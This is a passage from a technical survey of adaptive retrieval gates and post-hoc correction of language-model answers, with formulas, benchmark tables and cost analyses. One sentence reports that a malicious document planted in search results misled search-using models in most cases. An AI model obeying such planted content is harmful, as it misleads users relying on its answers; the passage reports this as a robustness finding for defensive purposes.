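In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built a gate that did not need the model to answer from memory first. They wrote PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, such as who directed a particular film, and looked up the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page. The gate retrieved a passage only if the views were below a threshold, which they set separately for each of 16 types of question.

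GPT-3, the main model they tested, was right on 34% of the questions by itself. One retrieved passage rescued 17% and harmed 10%, which raised its accuracy to 41%. Poor search caused much of the harm: the passage contained the answer for 88% of the rescued questions but only 14% of the harmed ones. With the best gate, accuracy reached 46.5%, which was 5.3 points above any method that treated every question alike. (That version also had GPT-3 write background passages of its own.)

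The gate made little difference for smaller models. They answered so few questions correctly without retrieval that the gate sent almost every question to search. *When to Retrieve* (2024) repeated the method with Llama 2 7B, and the best threshold led to retrieval for 99.86% of questions. The method also needs a popularity figure for each subject, which few question sets include.

These models are long obsolete, but deciding from the question alone is still attractive because it takes little computation. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) used 27 features of this kind, including popularity and question type, and reported accuracy comparable to other gates with much less computation.

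### The most a gate can gain

Suppose a perfect gate always chooses the right answer if either the closed-book answer or the one with retrieval is right. Compared with never retrieving, it gains exactly the questions that retrieval rescues. Compared with always retrieving, it gains exactly the questions that retrieval harms. Its lead over the better of those two policies is the smaller of the two gains:

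$$\text{gain of a perfect gate} = \min(\text{rescue rate},\ \text{harm rate})$$

For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with five Wikipedia passages, the rescue rate was 0.147 and the harm rate 0.132. Always retrieving was slightly better than never retrieving (55.5% correct against 54.1%). With a perfect gate, the model would have answered about 69% of the questions correctly, 13.2 points more than if it always retrieved.

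With passages from the TriviaQA pools, the rescue rate was 0.337 and the harm rate was 0.037. Always retrieving gave 84.1% accuracy, and a perfect gate would have raised it to 87.8%. Retrieval was far more useful here, but it did harm so rarely that a gate could have added at most 3.7 points.

A company that has run the paired test therefore knows the maximum gain a gate could offer over always searching before it builds one. With GPT-5 on SimpleQA, web search harmed at most 4.9% of the answers, so no gate could have added more than 4.9 points, although one might have avoided many searches.

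The measured limit is too high if answers vary from run to run. In the earlier example of two closed-book runs that differed only by chance, a perfect gate would seem to gain about 2 points, but only by choosing whichever run happened to be right on each question, which a real gate could not predict.

The same argument works for scores that penalise wrong answers more than refusals. The tester separately adds up the points that retrieval gains on some questions and the points it loses on others. The limit is the smaller total divided by the number of questions.

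### What the confidence signal has to predict

A gate that retrieves for half the questions should do better than retrieving for a random half. Suppose retrieval would rescue 59 of 400 answers and harm 53, as in the TriviaQA example with Wikipedia passages. Retrieving for a random 200 questions would rescue about 30 answers and harm about 27, for a net gain of about 3 correct answers. If a gate picked 200 questions with 45 rescues and 15 harms, the net gain would be 30.

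In general, if the gate retrieves for a share *p* of the questions,

$$\text{accuracy of gate} - \text{accuracy of random choice} = p\,(\bar{D}_{\text{retrieved}} - \bar{D}_{\text{all}})$$

where *D* is 1 for a question that retrieval rescues, −1 for one that it harms and 0 for any other, and the bars are averages. In the example, this is 0.5 × (0.15 − 0.015), or 6.75 points, which is the extra 27 correct answers.

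The signal therefore has to rank questions by how much retrieval would help, which is different from ranking them by how likely the closed-book answer is to be wrong. If the archive doesn't contain the answer, the model may fail with or without retrieval. Low confidence correctly predicts the failure, but the search is still wasted.

Dong and colleagues measured how well a model's closed-book confidence separated questions that added passages rescued from those they harmed. For the step from no passage to one, the AUROC was 0.63 to 0.74 in their seven main settings, where 0.5 is chance. For the step from one passage to five, it was only 0.44 to 0.58. Confidence can therefore help decide whether to retrieve, but it is almost no help in deciding how many passages to provide.

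Similarity scores from the search system sometimes did better at choosing the number of passages. Their AUROC for that step was 0.69 with the Natural Questions pools and 0.61 with the MS MARCO pools, but close to chance with the TriviaQA pools and not much better with Wikipedia.

### Gates compared with simpler policies

Researchers usually compare a gate with a system that reads five or more passages for every question, but a system that always reads one or two might do just as well as the gate. Dong and colleagues therefore compared gates with the best simple policy under the same cap on the average number of passages. A simple policy reads a fixed number of passages for every question or picks randomly between two numbers, such as one passage for half the questions and none for the rest. They chose every policy on development questions and scored it on others.

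The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the best confidence-based policy gained over the best simple one. The last column compares policies that take the same average time, including the time for the closed-book attempt.

| Questions and model | Passages from | Cap of half a passage | Cap of two passages | Cap of two, at equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | Pools | +7.5 | +1.1 | −3.0 |
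| Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B | Pools | +5.4 | +0.2 | −3.3 |
| MS MARCO, Qwen3-8B | Pools | +2.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | Wikipedia | +3.7 | +5.1 | +4.4 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B | Wikipedia | +2.9 | +0.6 | −2.7 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B | Wikipedia | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen3-32B | Wikipedia | +1.2 | +3.5 | +3.2 |

With a cap that averages half a passage per question, some questions must get none. Giving passages to the questions the model was least confident about beat choosing questions at random in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. These gains don't depend on retrieval making some answers worse, because a scarce passage helps more on a question that needs it.

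With a cap of two passages, the system can retrieve for every question, so a gate helps mainly by skipping retrieval that would make the answer worse. Retrieval did little such harm in these pools. When the simple policies could also read two or three passages for every question, they beat the confidence-based ones by 1.3 points on the TriviaQA pools at a cap of two, and by 2.1 points on the Natural Questions pools at a cap of three.

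The most convincing gain was 5.1 points, for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia passages. It stayed about the same under stricter scoring rules, and was about 30% of what a perfect policy could have gained under the same cap. On Natural Questions, the same model achieved only 4% of a similar potential gain. One likely reason is that retrieval raised its average accuracy there by nearly 9 points, so skipping retrieval on the wrong question did more harm.

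Qwen3-32B's 3.5-point gain on Natural Questions is much less secure, because it fell to 0.4 points under F1, which penalises the longer answers the model gave when given passages.

### Paying for the closed-book attempt

The gate needs a closed-book answer to every question, including those it then sends to search. Let *T*₀ be the time for the closed-book attempt, *T*ₖ the time to retrieve *k* passages and answer with them, and *s* the share of questions that skip retrieval. If the skipped questions would have taken about as long as the others, the gate is faster than always retrieving when

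$$T_0 + (1-s)\,T_k < T_k \quad\Rightarrow\quad s > \frac{T_0}{T_k}$$

For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia passages, the closed-book attempt took 107 milliseconds. Retrieving one passage and answering took 132 milliseconds, so the gate had to skip retrieval on more than 81% of the questions to save time. With five passages, retrieving and answering took 201 milliseconds, and the break-even share fell to 53%. Across the seven settings, the break-even share for a gate choosing between no passage and one was 73–96%.

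The shares are so high because the model spent most of its time generating text, at about 27 milliseconds per token, and relatively little reading the passages, so a closed-book answer takes almost as long to generate as one with retrieval.

Few gates skipped retrieval often enough to keep their gains at equal time. At a cap of two passages, the chosen policy skipped retrieval for 19% of the questions with the TriviaQA pools and for none with the other pools. At equal time, all three of these policies did worse than simple ones. The three gates that kept their gains all used Wikipedia passages and skipped retrieval for 60–86% of the questions. Rationing passages on the TriviaQA pools gained 7.5 points at the two-passage cap but lost 6.1 points at equal time, so it is useful only to a company that needs to save passages rather than time.

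These times are for short answers on one fast graphics processor, with a search index held in its memory. Web search is usually much slower. If a closed-book attempt took one second and a searched answer took five, the gate would only have to skip the search for 20% of the questions to make up the time spent on closed-book attempts. The same formula works with prices instead of times. A company can also start the search and the closed-book attempt together, which shortens the wait but saves no searches.

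Another way to avoid this overhead is to decide whether to retrieve before the model writes anything. *Rethinking LLM Parametric Knowledge as Post-retrieval Confidence for Dynamic Retrieval and Reranking* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier on the model's internal activations just before the first word of its answer. The paper reports 7.1% lower retrieval costs with accuracy still 5.6% higher. But the system also included a retrained passage ranker, so the accuracy gain can't be attributed to the classifier alone.

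A system could also search first and show the model the passages only if their similarity scores were high. With Wikipedia passages, these scores separated the questions that retrieval rescued from those it harmed about as well as closed-book confidence did (AUROC 0.71 to 0.76), and searching for one passage took 18 milliseconds. This design would need to be tested separately, and it wouldn't save money for a company that pays for each search.

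### Choosing a gate from 400 questions

In their 400-question pilots, Dong and colleagues chose a faster option only if the pilot ruled out a loss of more than a point. When several options were close, this cautious rule often led to a different choice than the full data did, but the choices were still mostly good.

For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia passages, the cautious rule's choice matched the one based on the full data in only 34% of pilots, but on average its choices were 2.1 points more accurate and 58 milliseconds faster than the best fixed policy. For Qwen3-32B on Natural Questions, the choices matched in only 8% of pilots, because the rule tended to pick slower but more accurate gates. A pilot of this size is therefore more useful for avoiding a bad policy than for finding the best one.

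Choosing a threshold also requires enough development questions. Gates for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia passages scored 2.6 points higher on the 120 questions used to choose the threshold than on new ones. With 960 development questions, the difference was 0.5 points. Adding a second threshold, to choose between one passage and five, made the difference slightly larger and did not improve accuracy, so a company should start with a single threshold.

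### Simple and complicated gates

Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared 35 ways of deciding when to retrieve, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six collections. Eight were complete systems from recent papers, and 27 were general measures of uncertainty, such as token entropy. They concluded that the simple measures were usually as good as the complete systems and required much less computation.

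The table shows results for TriviaQA and for 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several pages. The entropy gate uses the model's most uncertain token to determine whether to retrieve. AdaptiveRAG uses a trained classifier to choose between no search, one search and several. DRAGIN measures uncertainty as the model writes and can search several times during one answer.

| Method | TriviaQA, accuracy | TriviaQA, searches per question | 2Wiki, accuracy | 2Wiki, searches per question |
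|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 63.6% | 0 | 31.8% | 0 |
| Always retrieve once | 61.0% | 1 | 37.4% | 1 |
| Entropy gate | 65.0% | 0.22 | 37.6% | 0.95 |
| AdaptiveRAG | 62.8% | 0.54 | 45.4% | 2.64 |
| DRAGIN | 66.6% | 2.06 | 45.6% | 2.92 |

The TriviaQA results support this conclusion well. The entropy gate came within 1.6 points of DRAGIN's accuracy with about a tenth of the searches and less than a third of the model calls. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

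On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the two more complicated systems scored about 8 points higher than the entropy gate, so it is hard to call their performance comparable. The gate retrieved for 95% of these questions, which is nearly the same as always retrieving. The other two systems probably did better because they could search again after the first result, while the gate allows only one search.

Some methods that seem to need little compute may also need more than reported. One compares several sampled answers to the same question, but its reported 1.6 model calls per question on Natural Questions apparently leave out the extra samples, because the total matches one closed-book attempt plus 0.58 searches.

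Gates trained on one collection usually lost less than 4% of their accuracy on another, but they tended to search more often. A company that moves a gate to new questions should therefore check the cost of searches as well as the gate's accuracy.

### Tests on proprietary models

In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) tested a gate on three commercial models from mid-2026: gpt-5.5, gemini-3.5-flash and claude-sonnet-5. The interfaces gave no access to token probabilities, so each model stated its confidence along with a provisional answer. If the confidence was below a threshold, the system retrieved up to five passages from a small archive and asked the model again. The test used 500 questions from each of the six collections in the study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues.

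The table shows averages over all three models.

| Policy | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 40.1 | 0 | 529 |
| Always retrieve | 46.7 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Confidence gate | 48.3 | 3.95 | 1,540 |
| Perfect gate | 52.3 | 3.97 | — |

The gate used 20% fewer passages than always retrieving but 28% more tokens, because it needed an extra call for the provisional answer. Its F1 was 1.6 points higher on average, but it differed significantly from always retrieving in only three of the 18 combinations of model and collection, and in one of those always retrieving did better.

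The gate probably contributed little even to the average gain. For gpt-5.5, the system retrieved for 98.5% of questions, yet F1 was about 1.6 points higher than when it always retrieved. Skipping retrieval for the other 1.5% could have added at most 1.5 points, and only if every one of those answers had gone from completely wrong to completely right. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the system retrieved for every question and still scored 1.5 points higher. The gains more likely came from random variation in the answers or some difference in how the two versions called the model.

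Sah and colleagues also ran a check that avoids this problem, using the stated confidence to choose between the answers already produced with and without retrieval. For gemini-3.5-flash, retrieving for 63% of the questions gave an F1 of 50.0, the same as always retrieving. Choosing at random with the same retrieval rates would have scored about 48. The comparison is rough because it leaves out questions where the model gave no usable confidence figure, but it suggests that the gate could avoid over a third of the searches without reducing accuracy.

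Stated confidence predicted with an AUROC of 0.63 whether retrieval would help, which is at the low end of the range for the small Qwen3 models. The system retrieved whenever the model stated less than 100% confidence. This threshold triggered retrieval for nearly all of gpt-5.5's answers but less than two thirds of gemini-3.5-flash's, so a company that changes its model has to choose the threshold again.

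### Training the choice into the model

A developer can train the model to decide when to retrieve, rather than adding a gate. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

They first rewarded the model for correct answers, both from memory and with a search tool. Next, they had it answer each training question several times from memory. If at least half of the answers were right, they labelled the question as needing no search. They then rewarded the model for reasoning about what it knew and classifying the question the same way. In use, the model first decides whether to search, then answers from memory or with up to three searches.

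With Qwen2.5-3B, the trained model made 34% fewer searches than one trained to answer with search, which searched almost every time. It was also 20% faster, even with the extra decision step. Its average accuracy over seven collections was 36.0%, compared with 38.1% for the other model. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 39.0% and 40.7%.

Qwen2.5-3B trained without search scored 23.1%, so searching for a random two thirds of the questions would have given roughly 33% accuracy. Training the model to decide when to search added about 3 points to that.

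The Qwen model still often misjudged whether it could answer from memory. When it decided to rely on memory, it could answer correctly only about 45% of the time, averaged over the collections. The labels also record whether the model can answer from memory, not whether search would improve the answer, so the training doesn't teach it to recognise questions on which search is likely to fail.

Simply penalizing the model for each search worked less well. That version made even fewer searches, but its accuracy was 33.2%, and it often answered from memory when it should have searched.

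Searching less also reduced the trained model's exposure to harmful pages. When Lin and colleagues planted a malicious document in the search results, it misled the trained model in 77% of cases, compared with 92% for the model that nearly always searched. Both figures are far too high for a public service, so a developer would still need to teach the model to resist such documents.

### Models that decide for themselves when to search

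Many current assistants already choose when to search, write their own queries and search again if the results are poor. The formula for a perfect gate applies to them too, because it follows from counting right and wrong answers. The break-even formula also applies if the company adds a separate closed-book attempt. The measured gains, AUROCs and times do not apply, because they come mostly from small models that wrote short answers with reasoning switched off and could not reject a bad set of passages.

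With a strong model and good search, retrieval probably turns fewer correct answers into wrong ones, so a gate that decides when to retrieve can improve accuracy less. Saving time and money is then the better reason to use one. If the model makes that decision while reasoning, it also avoids the separate closed-book attempt that made so many gates slow.

These models don't necessarily decide well when to search. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that models often searched when searching did not improve the answer. The problem was worse in complex reasoning models and in systems built for long research tasks. Poor search results also made it worse, and it built up over the turns of a conversation.

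Search generally improved accuracy on answerable questions, but it also made models less likely to decline unanswerable ones. They were more likely to decline when the search results contained negative evidence. A test of when a model searches should include some unanswerable questions, because leaving them out would make frequent searching look better than it is.

A company can test how well the model decides when to search by running the same questions with search switched off, with search required, and with the choice left to the model. Suppose the model is right on 80% of questions without search and 90% with it, with a rescue rate of 12% and a harm rate of 2%. A perfect gate would reach 92%. If the model chooses to search for half the questions and is right on 89% overall, it does 4 points better than the 85% expected from searching for a random half. It does one point worse than always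 searching, so the company has to decide whether halving the number of searches is worth losing one point of accuracy.

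## Checking and correcting an answer after it is written

A gate makes one decision for a whole question, but a long answer often contains a single error among mostly correct claims. Post-hoc correction therefore works claim by claim. As with retrieval, it helps less and risks introducing more errors when the model already makes few mistakes.

### One answer, step by step

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a statement for a correction system to check. A model wrote that Justice Ashok Kumar Mathur headed India's 7th Central Pay Commission, which began in 2014 and submitted its report in 2016.

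1. Split the answer into claims. Here there are three: who headed the commission, when it began and when it reported.
2. Gather evidence on each claim. A web search finds a page that names Mathur as chair, with an appointment in February 2014 and a report on 19 November 2015.
3. Judge each claim as supported, contradicted or not covered by the evidence. The page supports the first two and contradicts the third.
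4. Rewrite or delete the claims that fail. The system changes 2016 to 2015 and leaves the rest alone.
5. Check the new answer for remaining errors and for anything lost.

The last step matters because cutting an answer down is an easy way to make it fully supported. Given the same text, EFEC, an older editor, kept only the statement that the commission began in 2014. That statement is true, but the edit removed who led the commission and when it reported.

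Systems differ in how they treat claims that the evidence doesn't cover. RARR tends to keep them, so some made-up claims remain, while *FactCorrector* marks them for removal. The better choice depends on how complete the evidence is. A company that checks answers against its full price list can safely delete a price that isn't on it, but a system that checks against a few web pages could easily delete a true claim that those pages leave out.

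### Gains and costs from 2022 to 2026

RARR writes questions about the text, searches Google for each one, and edits the text only if the evidence implies a different answer. It also rejects very large edits. On 150 answers by PaLM, an older Google model, RARR raised the share of sentences that people judged fully supported from 35% to 43%, and 90% of the edited answers kept their original intent. EFEC raised the share to 48%, but only 16% of its edited answers kept their original intent.

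Some of RARR's edits were wrong or incomplete. PaLM had correctly written that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. RARR's search found a page inviting people to watch it on MeTV, which shows reruns, and RARR changed the network to MeTV. In another answer, RARR corrected the number of fingers on each of Homer Simpson's hands from five to four, but left the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand.

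RARR was also slow because it searched separately for each question. *RAC* (Li and Flanigan, 2025) introduced Retrieval Augmented Correction, which searches once and corrects once. Compared with writing an uncorrected answer with retrieval, this method took 3.9 times as long on biographies and used 3 times as many tokens, while RARR took 70 times as long and used 21 times as many.

Li and Flanigan tested RAC on five models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table shows the percentage of biographical claims that Wikipedia supported. The columns for errors removed are calculated from the scores.

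| Model | No retrieval | Corrected | Errors removed | With retrieval | Corrected | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.7 | 79.8 | 61% | 90.2 | 91.5 | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8 | 80.0 | 60% | 90.3 | 91.2 | 9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.1 | 82.6 | 64% | 91.0 | 92.1 | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.9 | 88.2 | 44% | 93.4 | 93.7 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 90.6 | 94.7 | 44% | 92.7 | 92.9 | 3% |

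The gain shrinks from about 31 points for the small models to 4 for GPT-4o, partly because GPT-4o had fewer errors to repair, but RAC also removed a smaller share of them. When the model has already used retrieval to write its answer, the gains are so small that they could be due to chance. In that case RAC reuses the documents the model was given, so it can correct a misreading but can't supply a fact that the search missed.

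EVER, a slower method that corrects one sentence at a time, fixed some of the remaining errors. It raised GPT-4o's score with retrieval from 92.7 to 96.5, but took about 100 times as long as producing the answer without correction. It barely improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's score.

These results probably overstate how well RAC works, because both RAC and the grader relied on Wikipedia. The table also shows the best of several versions of RAC for each model, and in some versions GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected a smaller model's answers. On 100 LongFact questions, where the grader searched the web, GPT-4o's score without retrieval rose only from 71.9 to 73.6, with a margin of more than 11 points on each score.

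*FactCorrector* also reports larger gains on answers with more errors. On explanations of everyday subjects, half of them containing deliberate errors, its method raised precision from 62–78% to 84–97%, depending on the model that did the correcting. On answers about history that were already about 89% precise, the gain was between zero and roughly 4 points, and most rival methods made the answers worse. The same tool guided the corrections and scored them, so the reported gains may be too high.

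*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to avoid unnecessary work by stopping early. The model first answers from memory and rates its own claims. If the rating is high enough, the user gets that answer. If not, the system searches trusted sources on the subject, then the open web if necessary. It writes a new answer from what it finds, checks the claims again, and apologises if they still fail.

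Haque and colleagues tested the system on 650 questions from five collections, using Llama 3.1 8B as the base model. A larger model, acting as judge, preferred the system's answer on 365 questions and the base model's plain answer on 65. Most of the rest were ties, but 64 had no result because the search quota ran out. These preferences don't directly measure accuracy, and a test with only one base model can't show whether the gains would shrink with a different one. However, about 30 of the 65 losses came on questions where the plain answer was already good.

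On one collection of general questions, the early exit skipped the search 20% of the time. Like a confidence gate, it misses the model's confident errors. The later checks can also miss errors. When a question assumed that Lionel Messi had won a second World Cup, the system found pages about the 2022 victory and wrongly confirmed the second win.

### When correction pays

Let *e* be the share of claims that are wrong, *r* the share of those that the checker catches, and *s* the share of caught errors that the rewrite puts right. Let *f* be the share of correct claims that the checker flags by mistake, and *d* the share of those that the rewrite spoils. The change in the share of correct claims is then

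$$\text{net gain} = e\,r\,s - (1-e)\,f\,d$$

This is Pandey's formula for retrieval with each rate split in two: *g* = *rs* and *l* = *fd*. Setting the gain to zero gives the break-even error rate:

$$e^* = \frac{fd}{rs + fd}$$

Suppose that *r* = 0.8, *s* = 0.7, *f* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.5. If 30% of the claims are wrong before correction, correction raises the share of correct claims by 15 percentage points. If 2% are wrong, it lowers that share by 1.3 points. It breaks even when 4.3% are wrong.

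Measured values are rare because people have to review both the claims that the checker accepts and those it flags. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) reviewed both kinds in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against passages from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims that failed. Three runs with each of four search settings produced 1,920 corrected answers at under two cents each.

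Of the 606 claims the checker flagged, 284 were real errors, 235 were false alarms, and 87 agreed with a different source or a different edition of the guidelines. A doctor also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. Based on that review, about 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims, or roughly 450, were wrong. The second column of the table is calculated from these counts and from what happened to each distinct claim after rewriting.

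| | Illustration | Cardiology |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (*r*) | 80% | 39% |
| Caught errors repaired (*s*) | 70% | 64% |
| Correct claims flagged (*f*) | 5% | 1.7% |
| Flagged correct claims spoiled (*d*) | 50% | 20% |
| Break-even error rate | 4.3% | 1.3% |

About 4.9% of GPT-5.4's claims were wrong before correction, so correction should have helped, but only by about 0.9 points. The 3.2% estimate for missed errors is uncertain (its interval is 0.7–6.7%), so *r* could be anywhere from 23% to 75%. The 0.9-point gain doesn't depend on that estimate, because it follows from the errors the checker caught.

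Masimov and colleagues describe a much larger improvement of "roughly an order of magnitude", from 284 errors to 32 answers with an error. But the first figure counts claims and the second counts answers, and the comparison leaves out errors that the checker never flagged, which are still in the final text. When those are included, correction removed roughly a fifth of all the errors. Rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 real errors that the checker was still flagging at the end.

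Most of GPT-5.4's errors were near misses, such as a threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170. A checker is more likely to overlook these than an invented drug. If better models make fewer gross errors, *r* will tend to fall along with *e*, while the false alarms continue. The break-even rate for a strong model could therefore be higher than the rate measured on a weak one.

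Running the checker more than once catches more errors. A single run caught 36–41% of the 59 distinct errors the audit confirmed, and three runs together caught 71–80%. More runs also produce more false alarms, so repeated runs are most useful when a person reviews the flags before anything is rewritten.

Requiring a second checker to agree helps little, because at the measured rates the additional missed errors nearly cancel out the benefit of spoiling fewer correct claims. GPT-5.4, given the same passages, confirmed 82% of the real errors but also 48% of the false alarms. If the system rewrote only claims that both models rejected, it would spoil about half as many correct claims but miss about a sixth of the errors it now catches.

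The second checker was more useful for finding errors the first had missed. Among the claims the first checker had accepted, the doctor found errors in 3 of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed, but only 2 of the 89 it did not. Checking disputed claims is therefore a good use of a reviewer's time.

Other systems can do far more damage. In a human review of 30 of its corrections, *FactCorrector* fixed 67% of the wrong claims but failed to preserve 28% of the correct ones. If losing a correct claim is as bad as leaving an error, correction breaks even when 29% of the claims are originally wrong. When given 100 true claims with conflicting evidence, *FactCorrector* changed the meaning of 13–40% of them, depending on the model.

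A company can measure its own rates by having people grade the claims in one batch of answers before and after correction. A random sample of the accepted claims is enough to estimate *r*. If the checker flags few claims, people need to grade all of the flagged ones, because *s* and *d* both depend on them.

RAC's results also show that checking claims first, even with a poor checker, works better than rewriting them all when most are right, but can work worse when half are wrong. After retrieval, Llama 2's score fell from 90.2 to 81.4 when it rewrote every claim, but rose to 90.7 when it rewrote only those that had failed a check. Without retrieval, rewriting every claim raised the score from 48.7 to 79.8, while checking first raised it only to 50.4 because the model failed to catch most of its own errors.

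### Correcting without outside evidence

A model can also check its answer from memory, without a search, but it may repeat its mistake. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) reduced that risk with Llama 65B. The model drafted an answer and wrote a list of questions to test it. It then answered each question in a separate prompt that did not include the draft, so it could not copy from it, and revised the draft where the answers disagreed with it.

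In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but correctly answered "Chicago" when asked separately where she was born. Only about 17% of the names on Llama's lists were right, yet it answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly. Checking raised the share of supported facts in biographies from 56% to 71%, but reduced the average number of facts from 16.6 to 12.3. On average, each biography lost about 3.8 wrong facts and half a correct one. The loss of correct answers was greater in lists, where checking removed about a third of the correct names and three quarters of the wrong ones.

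The same year, Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that models often failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made their answers worse. The two findings are compatible, because separate questions help when a model can produce a fact if asked directly but fails to use it in a longer answer. They can't help if the model can't produce the fact even then, or can't detect a faulty argument.

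*From Architecture to Output* (2026) examined answers in which an early error led to others, using models that included the newer Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. The models never corrected themselves in the original answers. When asked directly for the fact they had got wrong, they were right on only 2 of 111 items, so Chain-of-Verification would have had almost no correct answers to use in fixing the errors.

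*FactCorrector*'s tests included GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model, correcting text from memory alone. The model raised the precision of the everyday explanations from 62% to 72%, compared with 84% when it had evidence. But it made the biographies and history answers much worse. The average loss on the history answers was equivalent to a fall from 89% to about 54%. Part of this loss may be because the grader found no evidence for the rewritten claims, which doesn't prove them false. The other three models lost much less on the history answers, or nothing.

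Newer models can often correct an error once someone has pointed it out. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) gave models their own answers with the false statements marked. GPT-5.4-mini improved most, and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash also acted on the corrections. Finding the errors is harder. An outside checker can do this, but it helps only if the model then acts on what the checker finds.

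Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before answering helps models recall facts they have stored, so it may already provide much of the benefit of Chain-of-Verification. If no evidence is available, withholding an answer the model is uncertain about, as in the consistency check by Kalai and colleagues, is probably safer than rewriting it.

### Deleting instead of rewriting

Deleting every claim that the checker flags removes the errors it catches without introducing new ones, though a false alarm also removes a true statement. Deletion is therefore attractive when errors are dangerous and an incomplete answer is acceptable.

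Deleting unsupported claims can also remove supported details. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared deletion with two kinds of rewriting on 916 answers. One claim combined an unsupported date with a supported prison sentence. Deletion removed both, while rewriting kept the prison sentence. But one of the rewriting methods replaced a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a line from the source about its menu, which counted as a success under measures of how much text survived. All three methods reduced the share of answers classified as hallucinatory by model judges, though that share varied widely between judges.

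#### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A system that deletes low-confidence claims needs a confidence threshold. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting this threshold so as to limit how often the remaining answer contains an error. Mohri and Hashimoto applied it to language models in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024).

The method needs a set of answers in which people have marked each claim as true or false. Each claim also has a confidence score, based, for example, on how often the claim recurs when the model answers the question again. For each answer, the tester finds the lowest threshold at which every claim scoring above it is true. Suppose an answer has a true claim at 0.9, a false one at 0.7 and a true one at 0.6. The threshold for this answer is 0.7, which removes the false claim but also the true claim at 0.6.

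Let α be the share of answers that may still contain an error. With *n* marked answers, the tester sorts their thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 answers and α = 10%, this is the 90th. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) gives the resulting guarantee. If *t* is the threshold that a new answer would need and *T* is the one chosen, then

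$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(t \le T) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

In this example, at least 90% of new answers should contain no false claims after filtering, and the rest could contain one or more. The guarantee applies only on average, so answers on one subject could have many more errors than answers on another.

An empty answer contains no errors, so it counts as a success. If more than a tenth of the marked answers contain a false claim with a very high score, a 90% target requires a threshold so high that few claims remain. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested stricter targets on three question collections with two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini. With stricter targets, more responses were fully supported, but they kept fewer claims, and in some settings many were empty.

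The new questions must also resemble the marked ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that current methods were not robust when the questions changed or the retrieved text included distracting material. It also found that small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim produced better scores than large models asked for their confidence, with far less computation. A company that uses this method should report the error rate, how many answers are empty, and how many still address the question.

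Deleting claims can also leave a conclusion without the step that supported it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) filters claims so that the remaining ones still form a coherent argument. This requires knowing how the claims depend on one another, which may be hard to establish outside mathematics and similar subjects.

### Leaving the check to the reader

A cheaper option is to show search results next to the answer and let readers find the errors. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 560 adults in the United States. Each person rated nine answers: three accurate, three with a minor hallucination and three with a major one. For a question about swallowing gum, the minor hallucination was that gum can often block the intestines, and the major one was that it causes uncontrollable laughter.

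One group saw only the answers. A second also saw three fixed Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search themselves. The table shows the average accuracy ratings, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

| | Accurate answer | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Fixed results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
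| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search made people modestly more sceptical of false answers. Even with search results, about 91% of which contained a correct answer, people rated answers with a minor hallucination above the middle of the scale. The ratings don't measure how many people spotted each error, so they can't be used as *r* in the formula.

People who ran their own searches also rated accurate answers higher and were more confident in their judgements. Fixed search results lowered the ratings of false answers about as much as people's own searches did, but did not raise the ratings of accurate ones. Both groups had a lower opinion of the language model afterwards, which gives companies a reason not to offer search results.

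Everyday readers would probably catch fewer errors. The participants knew their task was to judge accuracy, and the third group had to search before rating. The questions were also about common misconceptions, which are easy to look up. A wrong threshold in a clinical guideline is harder to notice and takes longer to check.

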